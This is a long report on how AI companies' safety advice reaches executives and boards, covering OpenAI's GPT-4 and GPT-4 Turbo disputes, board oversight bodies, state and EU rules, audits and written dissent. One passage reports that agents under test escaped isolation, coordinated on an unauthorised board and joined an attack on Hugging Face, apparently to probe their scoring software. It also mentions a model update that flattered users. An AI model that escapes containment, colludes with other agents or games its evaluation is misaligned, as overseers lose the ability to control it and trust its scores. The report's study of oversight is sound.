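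A company has good reason to announce that it held back a model over safety concerns, because the announcement shows regulators and customers that it takes safety seriously and may explain a delay they would notice anyway. It has no such reason to announce a release against advice, so the public usually learns of one only if an employee talks to a journalist, at some risk to their job, or if a court or official inquiry obtains documents.

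Public cases can't establish how often leaders override safety advice, because nobody knows what share of overrides or of cases of restraint comes to light. Suppose safety staff across the industry advise against 40 launches, and leaders follow the advice 20 times and override it 20 times. If one override in ten leaks and companies announce eight in ten cases of restraint, the public sees 2 overrides and 16 cases of restraint, so the override rate appears to be 11% when it is really 50%. The apparent rate can also be too high, because journalists look for conflict and many cases of restraint may be too small to announce, such as a launch that moves by a week or a feature that staff quietly drop. If four overrides in ten leak and companies announce only one case of restraint in ten, the public sees 8 overrides and 2 cases of restraint, and the rate appears to be 80%.

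The known cases of leaders overruling testers are probably also worse than average, because the public hears about bad decisions more often than good ones. OpenAI published its GPT-4o post-mortem because the update had visibly failed within days. If users had not noticed, the testers' unease would probably have stayed inside the company, along with any earlier doubts that proved unfounded. Known cases of restraint are hard to judge because nobody can observe what harm, if any, the withheld model would have caused.

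The number of overrides also depends on how much advice staff give. In 2023, current and former Google workers told Bloomberg that leaders had instructed ethics staff not to get in the way of new AI tools, and that those staff had come to think it was futile to speak up. A company whose reviewers have stopped recommending against launches could have fewer recorded overrides than one where staff object often and sometimes lose. Leaders can also avoid an override by launching without asking for advice, as happened with some releases that bypassed the Deployment Safety Board.

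## What have boards been told, and what have they not been told?

One OpenAI director learned informally that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead without its safety review. By November 2023, several directors no longer trusted what chief executive Sam Altman told them. OpenAI has since set up a board committee for safety, and Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust more ways to check what executives report. Both bodies still depend heavily on the people they oversee for information.

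### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which was not a board of directors, to review new models before release. Microsoft nevertheless put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the DSB had evaluated it.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, described the incident in court in May 2026. She was testifying in Musk's suit, which accused Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Campbell didn't think the model posed much danger, but she objected to the precedent because the company would need staff to follow its safety reviews reliably once its models became more powerful.

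*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Madhyamam's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft had told the *New York Times* that the India tests did not involve GPT-4, and confirmed GPT-4's use only after the *New Yorker* published its findings.

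Altman may not have known about the test when the board met. Madhyamam reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. But somebody at OpenAI had advised against the test, and somebody told McCauley about it. Whether Altman withheld the information or his staff never gave it to him, the directors were missing the same information.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (TechYes, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel. According to a trial report on Sarkari Forms, McCauley gave similar testimony and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo,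 though she may have been repeating what others had told the board.

Futurism's *Under Oath* points out that Murati spoke under penalty of perjury. She also runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and she described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". Kwon is better placed than either woman to say what the legal department had decided.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's team, testified that a board could not accept such conduct. The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains that Schizer was assuming Molo would prove his facts, so his opinion isn't evidence that the launch skipped a review. Murati's "No" concerns what Altman told her, and the DSB could still have reviewed the model if she or Kwon corrected the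 mistake in time.

### Why the directors stopped trusting Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman that month. Helen Toner, another director, testified that Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, had supplied the documents behind the decision (*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

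*The Atlantic* interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for a 2025 article. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the article's account of Sutskever telling three directors that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence. The board had already found that Altman had not been forthcoming on several matters, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's rules.

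McCauley told the court that directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" in the information they received. Altman hadn't told them about the decision to launch ChatGPT. According to TechCrunch, he also misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety policy. Murati described similar behaviour among the executives and said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

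Without the two executives' documents, the directors would have had little more than their own suspicions. The documents led the board to fire Altman, but he returned. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft worked to bring him back. Many employees stood to lose money if the company fell apart, because a sale of their shares was under way. Sutskever began pleading with the other directors to reconsider, and those who opposed Altman stepped down. Slashdot's summary also faults the board for not explaining clearly why it had fired him, which made it harder for employees to take its side.

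### Altman's side

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside review of Sam Altman's firing by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that the firing followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI did not publish the evidence behind these findings.

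The review weakens the claim that Altman was pushing dangerous products past his board. It doesn't rebut McCauley's complaint in court that directors could not trust what Altman told them. A board that can't trust what it is told might not find out whether a product is dangerous.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and that Musk's lawyers used the accounts of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to weaken a competitor of xAI. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but its verdict was on Musk's claims about the company's mission and doesn't settle what Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo.

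### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A month after the firing, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework let the board reverse executives' decisions (Tong, in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*). In May 2024, two weeks after launching GPT-4o, the company created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). According to Fortune (2024), the members were Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes and report to the full board, so Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions.

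He left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it can delay a release until its concerns are resolved. OpenAI restated this power in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* in February 2025. The committee can also demand the reports of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

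The committee's power covers "major model releases", and OpenAI largely decides which releases are major. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, might never have gone to the committee.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has used its power to delay releases. In a press interview in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have demanded that OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, or executives may have made that decision themselves and told the committee afterwards.

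Regulators have an interest in what boards are told. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO. A campaign coalition has asked Bonta to check whether the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, provides enough independent oversight (Economic Security Project).

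In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over three years, that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". An expert is more likely than most directors to notice that a briefing has left out an obvious test, but he still has to work out what else is missing.

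### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust receives the company's Risk Reports along with staff comments on the drafts, so the trustees regularly see what employees thought of the safety argument. OpenAI has not promised its directors regular access to such feedback.

In April 2026 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy to give the trust more power. The trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

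The change lets trustees get a second opinion even if management doesn't seek one. Their say over reviewers matters because a company choosing alone could pick a reviewer likely to agree with it. Anthropic still makes the selection, so the trust can reject a weak candidate but may not get the one it prefers.

Trustees also have to know when to ask for a review. They might do so if staff comments were unusually critical or the company's estimate was very close to a threshold. They would have had less reason to ask for a review of the February 2026 report, which did not mention the gap in the bioweapon classifiers that Anthropic disclosed in August.

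### What a board can't see

A briefing that leaves something out can look the same as a complete one. Suppose staff seriously object to one launch in five, and directors hear of no objection to the latest launch. If executives always pass objections on, there was none. If they pass on half, there is still an 11% chance that staff objected. If they pass on none, the chance is still 20%, and the directors have learned nothing about whether staff objected. Directors can't tell from the briefing how often executives pass objections on.

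Executives may honestly leave out an objection because they consider it too minor to mention or believe they have settled it. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a republished *New York Times* report, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on time. The *Times* saw the messages, but the employees are unnamed, and the claim that no extra security followed comes from them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

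If the employees are right, executives received the warning and rejected it. A director who later asked whether testing was on schedule could have received a truthful "yes" without learning what the company had sacrificed to stay on schedule.

Sometimes executives don't know either. In a report covered by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team noticed in late May 2026 that models under test had reached the open internet. With hindsight, the company wrote, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Yet according to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack in July. Both can be true if the team's observation never reached anyone who understood what it meant. In that case, even an honest briefing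 to the SSC in June would have left out the most important fact.

### Channels around management

Directors therefore need some information that executives haven't filtered. In 2023, OpenAI's board got it from a remark after a meeting and from documents that two senior people chose to hand over. Neither came through a formal procedure, and most employees don't have Sutskever's access to the board.

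Companies have written procedures for reporting breaches of their safety frameworks. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026, and employees who aren't sure whether a rule applies can now ask informally about a possible violation before accusing anyone. They can also take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to directors. OpenAI has promised to investigate reported breaches.

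Such channels do little for a tester who merely thinks a verdict is too confident. Anthropic's practice of passing on staff comments works better here, because an employee can write that the argument is weak. Whether employees do so depends on what they expect to happen to them, which was the main subject of a letter to the SSC in October 2026.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

At the start of that month OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni had worked on evaluating whether models behave as intended, and on agreements between companies to keep models' reasoning clear enough for people to catch misbehaviour.

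On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to preserve the monitorability of its models, set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and keep its promise to embed outside auditors.

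OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's reason the next day in a note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces. They said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but didn't describe it. They said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns, and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

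The two sides agree on very little beyond the dismissals themselves.

| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | Korbak was told it was how he communicated with METR, and believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Balesni was told he talked too much to outside safety groups | They broke policies on handling sensitive information |
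| Did they break the rules? | No. They followed the norms of the time, while OpenAI was still writing policies for the investigation | Yes, and the policies were clear |
| Did they leak to the press? | They deny leaking a story about less monitorable models, or the news of their own dismissals | The research leaders' note doesn't accuse them of either |
| What about the executive's emails? | Wang had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes | An earlier statement mentions policies on "accessing" sensitive information, without details |

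The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' own posts about what they were told. Korbak wrote that he received no details and nothing in writing. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* includes OpenAI's earlier statement. The researchers also mention a rumour that they shared a board-level memo. They say nobody at OpenAI raised the rumour with them, so they had no chance to respond.

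OpenAI has good reason to enforce confidentiality, since criminals and competitors would like to know how its models work. If the researchers did something serious that they left out of the letter, the company may be unable to describe it without revealing more. But the researchers can't rebut an unspecified accusation, and their colleagues can't learn from it which conduct to avoid. Wang told remaining employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

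Employees could become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. A tester who isn't sure what they're allowed to disclose may stop talking to evaluators and hesitate to write to a director. Fewer warnings would then reach the SSC, and its members might take that as a sign that there are fewer problems.

The committee could resolve much of this privately by reading the investigation's findings, comparing them with the written policies that applied at the time, and interviewing the three researchers. It could tell staff whether the dismissals were justified without publishing personal details. The researchers had written to the bodies that oversee management, but the public reply of 9 October came from management.

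In November, OpenAI went ahead with four embedded assessors, including METR, which the researchers had feared it would drop. thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of the NPR report, adds that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches staff at Apollo Research, one of the assessors, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under these terms, that employee can't raise a concern through Apollo without the company finding out. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask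 to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

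## Who can check a recommendation, and what would make it more reliable?

A director who depends on executives for information needs someone else who can see the evidence. Several outside checks now exist or are due to start soon. Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, the European Union has a code of practice, and six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. None of these measures requires a company to publish the advice its safety staff gave before a release.

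| Check | Starts | What companies must do | Does it reach the internal recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments at release; send the state summaries about internal use | No, although some staff warnings must go to directors |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a similar framework | No |
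| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Much the same as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | Possibly, because auditors may see whatever they reasonably need |
| EU code of practice | Legal duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Send regulators a report on each covered model before release | Partly, because the report must explain how the company decided |
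| White House accord | First deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee | No, because the auditor examines controls |

### What state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first US law on frontier AI safety. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a company's framework must cover, including how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy".

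At each release, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. It can therefore comply by describing its review process and summarising the results, without publishing the reviewers' advice or doubts. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain the summaries sent to the office through a records request.

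The law offers some protection against bad summaries. It prohibits a company from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

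SB 53 also requires large developers to let staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents report dangers anonymously, without going through their managers. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except anyone accused in the report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

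The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, so doubts about a rule-out may not qualify. The protected recipients are the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can act on the problem. They don't include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took a concern to one would need some other legal protection. A quarterly report could also reach directors after the launch.

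Incident reporting has gaps too. Under SB 53, companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring also counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies might therefore not have to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

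New York's RAISE Act originally required a "safety and security protocol" that, among other things, designated senior compliance staff. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators replaced the protocol with a framework modeled on California's. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act's text, as published by the New York State Senate, includes a section on rulemaking authority, so officials may be able to ask for more detail without a new law.

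From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Auditors must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may insist that they read documents on its premises and take no notes.

The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry them out. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. To check that OpenAI followed its own framework, an auditor would probably need to see whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and what the leaders did with it. At xAI, the auditor would first have to find out who makes the release decision.

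A company with a weak framework could still pass, because the audit tests compliance and not whether the release was wise. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still want to be hired again the next year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates sought an audit requirement in the California and New York laws without success, and that the delay until 2028 gives the field time to build expertise.

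### What the EU asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Signatories with the most capable models promise to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market.

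In the Model Report, a company must explain why the risks are acceptable, state its safety margins, and list foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders contributed. An honest description from OpenAI would mention the Safety Advisory Group and its advice, although the code doesn't require companies to include the recommendation itself.

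Only the AI Office receives the full report. The company publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Meta declined to sign the code but is still bound by the AI Act, so it has to show compliance by other means.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

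The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. They will monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent "auditor or evaluator" will assess the same controls from outside. An independent committee of each company's board will receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

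On 3 December, the companies met administration officials and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, they "will aim" for their board committees to meet by that January date.

The last layer could matter most, because directors would hear from an auditor as well as from executives. That would be a real change for Google and xAI, whose frameworks give directors no stated part in releases. But the auditor would check whether controls operate as intended, and every monitor could work perfectly while a safety team told the chief executive that a model was below a threshold it had crossed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no single testing method and no common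 auditor, so the results may be hard to compare across companies.

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump ordered officials in June to set up a separate, voluntary scheme to examine frontier models before release. The government could then test the models directly, without relying on a company's account of them.

### OpenAI reads its own rules

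California's law, SB 53, depends on frameworks that companies write and, at first, interpret themselves. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, shows the difficulty this creates. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires at that level.

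OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the safeguards as necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests, which measure related skills, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can hack but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to cause serious harm on its own initiative. But the company published this reading when it needed it, and the group that advises on whether safeguards are sufficient also helped establish that the rule didn't apply. The same reading would have been much easier to defend if OpenAI had clarified the clause before testing the model.

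Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), citing Fortune, describes a different complaint that the Midas Project made in September. OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, calls for giving each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four areas, including loss of control. The group could not find these levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had graded the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control.

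OpenAI said it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the basis of its approach and said the governance framework explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. That leaves an outsider unsure which document the company must obey. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said companies are free to write their own rules but must then follow them.

Neither complaint can lead to a fine under SB 53 unless the attorney general seeks one. When California sued OpenAI in November, its two claims were for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant and any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to the Associated Press, the state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices.

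The state may learn more from the case than from any summary that SB 53 requires. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and if the suit continues, its lawyers can ask for internal documents, which might include advice from safety staff. Litigation is a powerful check, but it is slow and usually follows visible harm.

### What outsiders found in the raw records

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, published reports on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR studied the agents' behaviour, reasoning and messages to one another.

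It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring software worked, not to steal the answers.

A two-line incident summary could easily have left out the coordination and the motive, and both affect what a company should do next. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding them better. Agents that help one another investigate how they are being scored cast doubt on the test results themselves. A safety team relying on scores from that environment would need to check whether the agents had earned them.

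The investigation came about six weeks after the attack, too late to prevent it, and OpenAI controlled what the investigators could see. This kind of access also depends on individual employees, and OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact, Tomek Korbak, in October.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR in October, and OpenAI signed with four organisations in November.

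Anthropic's arrangement looks closer to what an outsider needs to check a recommendation, because METR's staff will see much of what the company's own risk assessors see. At OpenAI, an assessor who reads the Safety Advisory Group's papers but can't see internal messages might never learn that a tester had asked for two more weeks.

Timing is a problem at both companies. METR's report on Anthropic's research speed in October, for example, came out in November. Evaluators can improve a release recommendation only if they see the evidence before leaders decide and finish while those leaders can still change their minds. A company could send its embedded assessors the draft recommendation when it goes to the chief executive, and pass their comments to the board unedited.

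The accord may make these arrangements more permanent. It allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably name the organisations they already work with. That would save time, but the evaluators would be both helping a company with its safety work and telling its directors whether that work was good enough.

### Safety cases

Companies often publish test results without explaining how the results support the verdict. Writing a safety case would force them to explain this. Staff begin with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not help a novice make a biological weapon", and break it into smaller claims that evidence can support or undermine. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe: it can't cause a catastrophe, the controls around it would prevent one, it can be trusted not to cause one, or,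 for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

Anthropic's reports come close to being safety cases, and METR's reviews of them are some evidence that this approach works, because METR could reject the staff survey without rejecting the whole conclusion.

A safety case can also become a defence of a decision already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards that a careful one would have caught. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company's staff could make the same mistake with a model whose predecessors caused no disaster, especially if the company has already announced a launch date.

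### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies should have internal auditors, as is common in other large companies. Internal auditors are employees, but they report directly to the board and are independent of senior management. They would check whether the company's risk management procedures work, give directors a more accurate account of the risk, and receive whistleblower complaints.

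OpenAI's directors learned about the GPT-4 test in India from a chance remark because information was filtered before it reached them. An auditor could check for such filtering by taking ten past launches and comparing the testers' drafts with what the board received. The directors would then know how often, if ever, objections were dropped before reaching them, which they can't learn from a single briefing.

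The evidence for internal audit comes mainly from other industries, since most AI companies' frameworks don't mention it. The EU code asks signatories to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, so AI companies may gain some experience of their own.

Schuett himself says the main weaknesses of audit are that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last weakness may be the hardest to fix in AI, because few people understand elicitation well enough to audit it, and the testing teams want them too.

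### Stated confidence levels

A recommendation could include a probability next to each verdict. "Below the threshold, with 70% confidence" would convey some of the margin, which "below the threshold" alone leaves out. The public version of Anthropic's August report left out how close its estimate was to the threshold.

Stating a risk as a number can also expose disagreement between staff and managers that a phrase like "the risk is low" would hide. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones.

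In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues found that a large set of numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament became less accurate when rounded into broad categories like those that analysts express in words. This supports giving probabilities as numbers, at least for questions on which people can learn from their mistakes.

People can learn from a release forecast only if later evidence can test it. Suppose a team rules out 20 risks, with 95% confidence each time. If that confidence is justified, later testing should overturn about one of those conclusions, and there is less than a 2% chance that it will overturn four or more. A team with four reversals should therefore lower its confidence. But nobody can check an estimate that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the number might lead executives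 to overestimate how much staff know. Stated confidence is most useful for claims that outsiders could disprove within months, such as "no tester will get the model to complete this attack".

### Written dissent

The easiest of these changes would be a dissent rule. Any reviewer who disagreed with the recommendation could add a page of reasons, and nobody could remove it before it reached the chief executive and the board. At OpenAI, directors would know if the Safety Advisory Group's chair had settled a close disagreement. At Google in 2023, senior leaders would have seen that two reviewers wanted to block Bard, no matter how their manager edited the rest of the evaluation.

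The Bard case is good evidence that such a rule could preserve information, but it doesn't show that leaders would have acted on that information. The US State Department has long had a formal channel for diplomats to object to policy. In 2016, 51 of them used it to call for military strikes against Syria's government, and the policy did not change. Written dissent still helps later, because a board or a court can compare the warning with what happened.

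That later use is also the most likely reason the rule would fail. Company lawyers know that a written objection could become evidence in a lawsuit like California's, so they may encourage staff to raise doubts in person. Reviewers who saw colleagues dismissed may avoid writing objections even without that advice. A company could counter this by asking every member of the reviewing group to record a view, including those who agree, so that a missing entry would need an explanation.

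### A reviewer who argues against release

People who prepare a case for release tend to select facts that support it, even when every fact is accurate. A company could ask one reviewer to write the best case for waiting from the same evidence, and send both cases to its leaders. In the example of three accurate summaries of one model, an executive who read the reassuring summary beside an alarming one would see that each had left something out. Microsoft's framework describes only recommendations in favour of release, so this step would put the case for waiting in writing there for the first time.

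Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that someone who truly disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. Listeners may discount an objection if they know a colleague was assigned to make it.

Anthropic's internal stress-testing team already does something similar when it critiques the company's risk reports. But the team looks for weaknesses in an argument, which is a narrower task than making the case for delay. An executive can read a critique that lists many flaws and still not know whether any of them is a reason to wait.

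The role would also fail if the reviewer got the finished report two days before launch, with no time to rerun a test. Given the findings on genuine dissent, a company would do better to choose someone who already has doubts about the model, pick a different person for each launch, and give them access to the raw results as soon as the testers have them.
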